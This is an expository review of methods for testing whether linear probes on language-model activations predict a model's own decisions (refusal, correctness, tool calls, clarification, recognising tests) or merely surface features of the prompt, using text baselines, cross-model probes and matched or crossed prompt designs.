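With 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs once in a prompt gets a value of 4.6 if ten prompts contain it and 0.1 if 900 do. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* points out that this is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations.

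Some papers compare their probes with several predictors that see only the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses classifiers on words, on short sequences of letters, and on 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation. It also uses a probe on the average of the vectors that enter the model's first layer, before any layer has processed the prompt.

In Kazei's study of Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's advantage shrinks as the predictor it is compared with improves. The table gives each predictor's accuracy on two of the study's labels.

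| What the predictor uses | Correct or not | Refusal or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common outcome) | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| Word counts | 76.7% | 82.0% |
| Length, year and similar statistics | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| The same statistics and the subject area | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| The same statistics, the subject area and the expected difficulty | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Activations | 82.4% | 89.4% |

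The probe beats always guessing the most common outcome by 12.4 points for correctness and 16.2 for refusal, and it beats the best text-based competitor by 2.4 and 7.4. The 2.4-point gain probably overstates the probe's advantage, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four competitors. On the 153 questions about obscure facts from before the training cutoff, the correctness probe was less accurate than the simple text statistics (80.5% against 83.0%).

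### Why refusal is easier to predict than correctness

According to Kazei, the contrast arises because a model has to encode its own refusals but not whether its answers are correct. If so, probes should improve on prompt-only predictors more for refusal than for correctness in other models too.

The results from other models are mixed. For refusal, the probe beat the best text predictor by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama result is a weak test because that model refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly. A text predictor could therefore tell almost entirely from the event's date whether the model would refuse, so the probe had little room to improve on it.

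The explanation fits Llama's correctness probe less well. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two standard sets of factual questions, the probe beat the best text predictor by 24.9 and 21.3 points. The margins for refusal on the same sets were 18.4 and 25.4, so the activations added about as much for correctness as for refusal. When Kazei left out the refusals, the correctness margins were still 20.8 and 17.7. Qwen3-1.7B's correctness margins were only 4.4 and 9.6, and a larger Qwen model did little better on PopQA.

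Kazei suspects that Llama's training accounts for the difference. Its developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which rewards a model for estimating whether it would answer correctly. This is plausible, though the models differ in many other ways. The original explanation is also limited, because although a model need not represent its own correctness, some models seem to. The contrast in the table may therefore be specific to Qwen.

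The grader also affects which probe beats word counts by more. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. With labels from a stricter grader, a Gemini model that could search the web, the refusal probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The graders disagreed on only 102 of the 784 answers.

Refusal may be easy to predict from Qwen's activations simply because nearly all of its refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". The ten tokens that the probe's direction most favored were all forms of "as". The probe worked best at the final layer, right before the model scores the next token, so it could do well just by recovering the score for "As". Correct answers have no such word in common. In a sample of 60 post-cutoff questions, all 30 refusals began with one of a few typical openers, but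 only three of the 30 wrong answers did. The first word of each response would have been enough to classify 57 of the 60 correctly, or 95%, whereas the probe was 87.0% accurate on post-cutoff questions. The refusal margin is good evidence that the probe detects something that word counts miss, but it may be detecting little more than the next word.

### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder can place "Is it raining in Tokyo?" and "What is the weather in Tokyo?" close together, even though representing them by the words they contain makes them look quite different.

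*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* compares a language model's activations with embeddings from a small encoder, BGE-small. For each tool, the researchers averaged the model's activations over other requests that need that tool. They assigned each new request to the tool whose average was most similar to the model's activations on that request. They did the same with the encoder's embeddings, which covered only the user's request and not the list of tools. On BFCL, the encoder identified the right tool 81% of the time. The table gives the results for three language models, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.

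| Model | Base: writes the right call | Base: activations identify the tool | Instruction-trained: writes the right call | Instruction-trained: activations identify the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% | 90% | 53% |

The base models' activations usually identify the right tool even though these models almost never call it, so those correct predictions can't come from a call the model is about to make. The base models might fail only because they don't know the required format, so the researchers also tried writing the beginning of the call for them. Gemma still did poorly, but another base model, Qwen 3 4B, wrote calls well with or without this help.

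The encoder remains competitive when the topic is less informative. On MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, compared with 43% to 77% for the activations of three instruction-trained models. With a better linear classifier, the activations scored 57% to 79% and the encoder scored 74%.

All of these scores are for predicting the tool a request needs, which differs from the tool the model calls whenever the model makes a mistake. The activations also helped predict those mistakes. Wrong calls were more likely when a request's activations were about equally similar to the average activations for two tools. This signal predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, and it beat the model's confidence in its first token on three of them. That comparison doesn't show whether the encoder's embeddings would identify the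 same ambiguous requests.

The researchers also tested a probe on the model's own next tool call in airline customer-service conversations, where all the tools share a topic. The probe did better than probes trained on shuffled labels or on noise, but a probe that detects telltale words would also do better than those.

### Competitors that are too strong

A larger embedding model captures more of the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations help predict how a story continues, uses one that outputs 3,072 numbers per text. Its input is exactly the part of the story that the language model has processed. Matching the input this way matters for probes applied during a chain of thought, because word counts from the prompt alone, like those of Mendi and Bent, miss the reasoning that the probe can draw on. The paper requires the activations to beat two versions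 of the embedding, but notes that beating them would show only that the activations predict better than those embeddings, not that the text lacks the information.

The probe's strongest competitor is a language model fine-tuned to predict the target model's behavior from the prompt. In the work on looped language models, such a model did better than a word-based classifier.

But a predictor fine-tuned from a copy of the target model can repeat the target model's own computation. If a researcher freezes the copy's weights and trains only a new linear layer on the activations at the last token, the result is the probe itself, which is also a prompt-only predictor because its only input is the prompt. With enough data, a fine-tuned copy should therefore match the probe whatever the probe detects, so a tie doesn't show whether the probe detects the model's own decision or only something about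 the prompt.

Weaker prompt-only predictors have a milder version of this problem if they can do the task themselves. In tool selection, for example, the task is to match a request to the right tool, and the encoder succeeds 81% of the time. Its tie with the activations shows that the right tool is easy to infer from the request, but not whether the model has already chosen one.

Seo and colleagues chose a small encoder for their Approximate Question-side Effect to avoid this problem. Testing the encoder on the questions themselves is one way to check such a choice. If it can't answer them but still predicts which ones the language model will get right, it is presumably relying on the kind of question.

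### Removing cues and making them misleading

Researchers can also test a probe by removing part of the text the model reads. This is useful for systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model along with the question, because a probe that detects unsupported answers in such a system should need the documents. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this by giving a model ready-made answers, some supported and some not. The model received each answer with the question and documents, with only the question, or alone.

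On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe with the full input scored 0.97 on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and guessing scores the share of answers that are unsupported. With only the answers, it achieved 80.6% of that gain over guessing. A model can hardly check a company's figures from memory, so most of the signal presumably came from how the unsupported answers were written. With only the answer, the probe did nearly as well as with the full input on a set where a Gemini model wrote the false answers, but it did much worse on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers.

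These probes classify finished answers, but the same test would work for upcoming behavior. A researcher could delete the list of tools from each prompt, run the model again, and check whether a probe on the new activations still predicts which of the original prompts led to a tool call. If it does, the prediction can't depend on how well the request fits the tools.

Another option is to write prompts in which the usual cues are misleading. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes on 1,600 requests to predict three things: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. They tested the probes on 920 ordinary requests and 220 misleading ones, and counted a prediction as correct only if all three parts were right. One misleading request says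 that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

| Predictor | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

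The probes beat the best competitor by 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by 20 to 24 on misleading ones, so they can't be relying only on the cues that the competitors use. But the probes' own scores were 30 to 34 points lower on the misleading requests, so they do rely on such cues considerably.

The labels here describe the request, so the lead shows that the activations contain a better analysis of the request than the competitors do. It doesn't show that the models act on this analysis. When Choo and colleagues asked the same models to classify the ordinary requests in words, the models got all three parts right only 54% to 69% of the time. (They had four examples to learn from, while the probes had 1,600.)

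For a model's own behavior, the informative prompts would be those with misleading cues that the model ignores. If a misleading title causes an unnecessary search, a predictor that relies on the title will forecast the search correctly. That predictor fails only when the model ignores the title.

### Measuring what the activations add

There are several ways to measure a probe's contribution against a suitable competitor, and they can give quite different impressions of the same probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used several of them on one problem. They wrote sets of four physics questions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square meters. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability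 it assigned to this answer fell by nearly two thirds from the first version to the last.

The researchers called a set sensitive if the probability fell by at least 39% from the first version to any of the others. They trained a probe to predict this from the activations before the answer, averaged over the four versions. On 135 sets, half of them sensitive, the probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for word counts and 0.727 for a classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

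The probe therefore leads one baseline by 0.11 and the entropy classifier by 0.03. To test whether the smaller lead could be luck, the researchers drew 135 sets at random with replacement, scored both predictors on the same draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show that the probe is better than the entropy classifier. The researchers conclude that weak baselines make probes look better than they are, and recommend comparing a probe with the simplest signal that could plausibly explain its accuracy.

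This is good advice for someone deciding whether to use a probe. But the entropy classifier uses probabilities that come from running the model on the prompt, so it isn't a prompt-only predictor. If the probe only ties with it, that suggests the probe adds little to the uncertainty already visible in those probabilities, but it isn't evidence that the probe merely detects the kind of question.

Researchers can also compare nested models, one with the activations and one without, as in conditional probing. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar started from nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length. Adding the activations raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.001 to 0.137. But entropy alone had scored 0.727, better than all nine measurements together, probably because 135 sets are too few to fit them all well. Compared with entropy alone, the gain is only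 0.045. A weak baseline can therefore exaggerate a probe's benefit in a nested comparison, as it can in a direct one.

Regressing a feature out, as Di Cicco did with length, instead tests whether the probe still works without that feature. In the physics data, a probe trained to predict correct answers also predicted sensitivity, with an AUROC of 0.766. The sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain. The two probes must therefore rely largely on different information, which suggests that the sensitivity probe does more than detect hard problems.

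The drop in score after such a regression doesn't measure how much the probe relied on the feature, because regression removes everything that varies with the feature, including real signals. If longer programming problems tend to be harder, removing length from the activations also removes some of their information about difficulty.

When the feature divides the prompts into groups, the researcher can score the probe within each group. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar tested one of their probes on 15 new sets, and it reached an AUROC of 0.820. Ten of the sets varied the units of a quantity, and the other five contained an irrelevant number with the same units as the answer. Within the two groups, the AUROC was only 0.688 and 0.667. Judging from these scores, the probe seems to have correctly ranked 26 of the 28 pairs of sets from different groups, but only 15 of the 22 pairs from the same group.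 Most of its success came from recognizing the type of question, and 22 pairs are too few to show that it did anything else.

### Predicting free choices without a brain scan

Brain researchers had a similar dispute more than a decade ago. In experiments from 2008 and 2011, people in a scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Activity at the front of the brain predicted which button they would press with 57% to 60% accuracy, up to 10 to 12 seconds before they said they had decided.

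In *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) repeated the task without a scanner. People are bad at choosing randomly, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict each choice from the previous one. It was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 participants who met the original study's criterion for balanced responses. For 19 of the 20 participants, it was right 55.4% of the time, not reliably better than chance. In a second task, people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. Scans had predicted this choice with up to 71% accuracy, and the previous choice alone predicted it with 64.1% accuracy.

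Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give an example with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S): S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each option occurs five times, but S follows A in three of five cases, and A follows S in three of four. Predicting a switch every time is right for six of the nine later choices, and with a coin flip for the first choice, the expected accuracy is 65%. Part of this is hindsight, since the rule comes from the same ten choices. They argue that predictions from a brain scan should have to beat this kind of prediction and not just 50%.

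Lages and Jaworska accept that their results don't refute the brain studies, because two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, who were behind the brain scans, tested directly whether the scans contained only a leftover trace of the previous choice in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014). If so, the scans should predict the previous choice better than the next one. In their data, the previous choice predicted the next with 62% to 64% accuracy, so a scan would have to reveal the previous choice about 86% to 92% of the time to predict the next with 60% accuracy through this link alone. When they relabeled the scans with the previous choice, they found no detectable information about it. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, a later brain-scanning study, used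 the same check and describes it as an accepted control.

This defense is harder to make for probes on language models, because brain scans are noisy, while activations often encode surface features almost perfectly. Kazei's probe almost always identified questions about events after the training cutoff, so a probe for refusal could use the date with hardly any loss of information.

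## Whether another model reading the same prompt predicts as well

A probe that beats word counts and sentence encoders may do so only because a language model represents the prompt better than they do. Researchers can check this with a second language model. They give both models the same prompts and record the first model's behavior. To predict that behavior, they train a self-probe on the first model's activations and a cross-model probe on the second model's.

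A cross-model probe can't be reading the first model's decision, because it uses the activations of a second model, which didn't produce the behavior. It can predict the behavior only from properties of the prompt and whatever the two models have in common. Information specific to the first model can therefore show up only as better predictions from the self-probe, which uses the first model's own activations.

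Such an advantage could also mean that the first model represents prompts better, so researchers have to use each model's activations to predict both models' behavior. If model A's activations are best for predicting both A and B, A probably represents prompts better. If each model's activations best predict its own behavior, a difference in how well the models represent prompts can't explain both results.

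The result is also ambiguous when the second model's activations predict the first model's behavior equally well. Models tend to learn the same facts, so a probe on the second model may detect that it has learned an answer, which is good evidence that the first model has too. Sometimes, though, the prompt alone is clearly enough for the prediction. For example, base models' activations identified the right tool even though those models almost never called it.

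### Correctness on five sets of questions

Ashuach and colleagues ran this test on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K), each with 1,000 to 10,000 questions. They trained linear probes at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and averaged each probe's AUROC over the layers. Their "premium gap" is the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best competing probe.

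On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on the factual sets, but Gemma's activations also tended to be the best outside source for predicting the other models. That suggests Gemma's activations capture more useful information from the prompt, whichever model is being predicted. For Llama and Qwen, the gaps on factual questions were close to zero, and no model's self-probe had an advantage in math.

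The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real signal. On average, two models had the same result on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems, so a probe on Gemma's activations could often predict whether Llama would succeed just by detecting whether Gemma would.

They therefore scored the probes again, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the premium gap against the best cross-model probe. These results come from an extended experiment that added the larger Qwen 3 32B.

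| Model predicted | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreements | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreements | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.006 | 0.015 | −0.014 | 0.000 |

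With only the three smaller models, the gap on disagreements was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual data set. With the larger competitor included, all nine gaps remained positive, but two, both on Mintaka, were no longer significant. On MATH, the gap on disagreements was slightly negative for all four models.

The reported factual gap is about 5%, which is the share of the distance between the best competing probe and a perfect score that the self-probe closes. For the three smaller models, the gap in AUROC is only 0.015 to 0.034, or 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer.

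The gap on factual tasks is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It becomes reliably positive at about layer 10 to 15, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. The paper connects this pattern to the retrieval of stored facts, which other research places in the middle layers. On math, no layer shows a consistent advantage, and on GSM1K the competing probes do better at most depths.

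### What the filter does to the comparison

Scoring only the disagreements puts the cross-model probe at a disadvantage, which may account for part of the gap. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and each alone is right on another 100. A probe on the second model's activations that perfectly detects whether the second model will be right would also correctly predict the first model's result on 800 questions, with an AUROC of 0.80. But it would be wrong on all 200 disagreements, so its AUROC there would be 0.

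A probe that detects only how hard a question is would score 0.5 on the disagreements. If both models have the same chance *p* of answering a question correctly, and their results are otherwise independent, the chance that only the first is right is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that only the second is right is the same, so difficulty doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

Together, these two cases can produce a gap that comes from information about the second model, even if the first model's activations contain nothing specific to the first model. On the disagreements, the self-probe uses difficulty and scores 0.5. The cross-model probe uses difficulty plus a signal of the second model's own success. That signal helps on the full test set but hurts on the disagreements, where the cross-model probe scores below 0.5.

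Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection in an appendix. Disagreements tend to occur on borderline questions, whose activations might differ in a way that favors self-probes. They answer that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the competing probes get substantially worse while the self-probes keep an advantage. This reply doesn't address the handicap, which would also hurt the competing probes more.

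The contrast is also less sharp than the reply suggests. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe and the best cross-model probe both lost most of their predictive power on disagreements. The reported gaps and percentages imply that the self-probe fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on disagreements, and the cross-model probe from about 0.73 to 0.50.

The absolute scores limit how large the handicap can be. On factual disagreements, the best cross-model probes for the three smaller models scored roughly 0.48 to 0.56. They would have scored far below 0.5 if they had relied mainly on the success of the model whose activations they read. They seem to rely mostly on shared difficulty, although other useful cues could hide a small handicap, which would still matter because the gap is also small.

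The math results show that the filter doesn't automatically create a gap. The models disagreed more often in math than on factual questions, yet the self-probes gained nothing. But the handicap arises only if the competing model's activations contain information about its own success beyond the question's difficulty. If they contain none in math, there is no handicap there. The null result therefore suggests that factual questions produce some model-specific signal, but it doesn't show which model's activations contain it.

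The researchers found the factual gap in every pair of models and in both directions. If the gap requires a model-specific signal in at least one member of each pair, then at most one of the three models can lack it. So the evidence for *some* model-specific information is fairly good, but the premium gap doesn't measure how much of it a particular model has. The self-probes' scores on disagreements, about 0.50 to 0.57, suggest that it is weak. (The probes trained on all questions, where shared difficulty is the most useful cue, so a probe trained for this purpose might extract more.)

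Retraining the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong would create a new problem. A probe reading the second model's activations could detect that the second model will fail and predict that the first will succeed. A cleaner test would compare the probes on all the questions the second model got wrong, and separately on all those it got right. The second model's result is constant within each group, so a signal of its success would no longer be systematically misleading.

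The authors conclude that success in math depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent. Timing may also matter, because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens for a math problem but only 32 for a factual question. Much of what determined success in math may therefore have happened after the probe made its prediction.

### A better reader or a decision

Correctness is a hard case for cross-model probes because models agree so often. They can differ much more in the kind of response they give. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as asking for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of answering in 60 cases, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 42, and the other four models did so at most five times each.

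Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama would ask for clarification. The probe was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of response, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20, and from layer 36 on it stayed between 0.83 and its peak of 0.866. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses, reached 0.72.

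The small model's score shows that much of the 70B model's behavior can be predicted from the prompt alone. According to Jalal-Kamali, this is because the requests that led to clarification were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The remaining margin of about 15 points could come from a decision in the 70B model, but Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of it may come from the larger model reading the prompt in more detail.

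A 1B model is a poor test of that possibility because it may miss the social awkwardness of a request that a 70B model recognizes easily, even if neither has decided how to respond. Another model of about 70 billion parameters would have been a better match, especially one that rarely asks for clarification. If a probe on that model's activations also predicted Llama's requests for clarification with 87% balanced accuracy, the 70B model's advantage over the 1B model would come from understanding the prompt better. The data set is also small, so a 15-point difference corresponds to only about 15 prompts.

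Jalal-Kamali steered the activations along a direction calculated from the two kinds of response. The rate of clarification requests on 50 test prompts ranged from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% without steering. Removing the direction from every layer cut the requests from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that Llama uses the direction when choosing how to respond. But as with Cox and colleagues' steering, the direction may represent a property of the prompt, in this case its ambiguity, so the result doesn't establish what the 15-point margin means.

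### Learning from other models' records

*Generalized Correctness Models* compares fine-tuned language models instead of probes. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictors also received the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. A predictor that knows the subject can check an answer without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, and the researchers attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge. Qwen answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

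To remove this advantage, they also trained predictors that received only the question. Qwen and Llama then did about equally well at predicting Qwen's success, and also at predicting Llama's. In the paper's main comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

Those two figures are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model, and two predictors that had learned nothing would also tie. The ties in Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets are more informative, because their probes clearly beat chance in AUROC.

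The second part of the paper gives better evidence that much of what predicts correctness is common to many models. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen 3 8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen 3 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen 3 8B's own graded answers. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853), even though it had never trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

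These predictors received the full answer, so they could have succeeded partly by checking it. But even when given only the question, the general predictor was about two percentage points more accurate than the specialized ones. It had trained on eight times as many examples as each of them, which may explain some of its lead. Still, if a model's success depended mainly on its own peculiarities, records from other models should not have helped this much.

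The researchers conclude that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues' results are compatible with the slightly weaker conclusion that a small model-specific signal may exist, but adds so little on ordinary test sets that a better reader or more training data easily outweighs it.

### The same test for verbal reports

Researchers have applied the same logic to models that describe activations or behavior in words. One approach passes a target model's activations to a second model, called a verbalizer, which answers questions about them. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) compared two such methods with a baseline that received the original text but no activations. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged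 64% both with the better method and with the text alone.

They then trained the target model on invented people with invented attributes, so that the verbalizer could not know the answers. Both methods scored zero. A follow-up used a larger set of invented people and at most ten possible answers per question. Both methods still scored zero, even after the researchers trained one of the verbalizers on the same invented facts. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some learned information that the verbalizers' descriptions left out.

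Another approach is to ask a model to predict its own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new data sets. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. The advantage did not extend to harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

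Later results are mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It contrasts Binder and colleagues' finding with *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), in which models' grammar judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The 2025 paper also notes that inherent differences between two models can make one better at predicting itself without any introspection.

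Some newer experiments do find an advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models without special training estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

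In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict how an intervention would change a target model's output. When the target was Qwen 3 8B and the intervention replaced some of its activations, Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64.0% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 54.1%. When the intervention removed a hint from a question, Qwen did so in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%.

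Part of the advantage in such experiments may come from similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. In another test, the explainer received a vector from Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe what it represented. The closely related Llama 3 8B did this as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and explainers generally did better when their activations resembled the target's. Such similarity is less likely to explain the results of the hint test, where the explainer receives only text.

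Other recent comparisons find no advantage for models predicting their own behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after an edit renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on such data about another model predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also finds no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and suggests that the explaining model's general ability matters at least as much.

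*The Quine Test* (2026) shows how unequal information can look like self-knowledge. A model's descriptions of its own choices at first seemed better than those by outside observers, but the two had worked from different information. When both received the same 90 observed choices and the same instructions, the self-written descriptions scored 0.781 for fidelity and the observers' scored 0.771, a difference well within the margin of error.

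A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can without having access to a decision it has already made. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute the answer it would give and then work out the property it was asked about, which they call self-simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would count as privileged access, because another model can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. Self-simulation would be easiest for short answers, which may help explain why the advantage disappeared on longer ones. But a model that simulates its answer when asked about it is running the computation again, much as a researcher with a copy of the model could.

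## Whether the prediction survives when prompts are matched

A cross-model probe may do worse only because the second model understands the prompts less well. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a single model and choosing prompts whose surface features don't predict its behavior. If a probe still predicts the behavior, it must be using something other than those features.

### How to build matched prompts

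The simplest approach is to match prompts on one feature, such as length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared benchmark questions with real user requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so a probe could have told them apart partly by length. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

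Researchers can also write the same task in two formats, such as an ordinary message and a multiple-choice question, so that no one can predict the format from the task's content.

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in as little as one word. Such pairs are useful because, as Sion proves, a predictor that uses only what the two prompts share can't exceed 50% accuracy on pairs whose correct answers differ. It has to make the same prediction for both prompts, so it gets at least one wrong.

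The drawback is that the edited word may itself predict the behavior, as the verb did in Gong and colleagues' paired coding prompts.

In a crossed design, each value of a surface feature, such as the prompt's verb, appears equally often with each behavior. If half the prompts with each verb lead to a tool call, the verb alone can't predict the call.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model either answers a question directly or searches the web first. In a researcher's data, the model answered every multiple-choice question directly and searched before answering every free-form one. Two of the model's activations matter. One is 3 for multiple-choice questions and −3 for free-form ones. The other is 1 if the model is about to answer directly and −1 if it is about to search.

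Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the researcher trains a probe by subtracting one average from another. Here, subtracting the average for searches, (−3, −1), from the average for direct answers, (3, 1), gives (6, 2). The probe multiplies the format activation by 6 and the behavior activation by 2, adds the results, and predicts a direct answer if the sum is positive.

In crossed data, each format leads to each behavior equally often. The average is then (0, 1) for direct answers and (0, −1) for searches, because the two formats cancel out. The difference between these averages is (0, 2), so the new probe doesn't depend on the format.

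| Question and behavior | Activations | Score after training on the original data | Score after training on crossed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, direct answer | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Multiple choice, search | (3, −1) | 16 (wrong) | −2 |
| Free-form, direct answer | (−3, 1) | −16 (wrong) | 2 |
| Free-form, search | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |

The original probe is correct on all of its training data but on only half of a crossed test set, which is no better than predicting from the format alone. Testing on crossed data therefore shows that the probe relies on the format, and training on such data keeps it from learning to do so.

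Researchers can choose a prompt's format but not the model's behavior, so they have to run the model on many prompts first and then balance the results. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes two ways to do this: dropping examples until the groups are equal in size, or giving more weight to examples that go against the pattern.

Both methods make the result less precise. In the made-up case of the 200 prompts, only ten prompts with the telltale word led to a no, and only ten without it led to a yes. Keeping ten prompts from each of the four groups leaves 40 out of 200. The researcher could instead keep all 200 and count each of the 20 exceptions nine times, but the result would then depend so heavily on those exceptions that it would be only about as precise as one from 72 equally weighted prompts.

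Balancing can also hide a real cause. If the model searches less often because a question is multiple-choice, a balanced data set won't show that the format affects its behavior.

### Recognizing a test from its format

Devbunova used a two-by-two design to examine probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The same design would work for predicting behavior, although these results don't directly concern it, since recognizing a test is different from choosing an action.

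These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose, so Devbunova added two more groups. She used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark as tests in an informal format. She also had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, to get real requests in a test format. The table gives the percentage of each group that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

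| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | test | test | not a test | not a test |
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Format and purpose crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe averages 51% accuracy across the four groups, about what a rule that checks only the format would achieve. It responds to layout but hardly at all to tone. After the language model rewrote the user requests in formal academic prose, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests.

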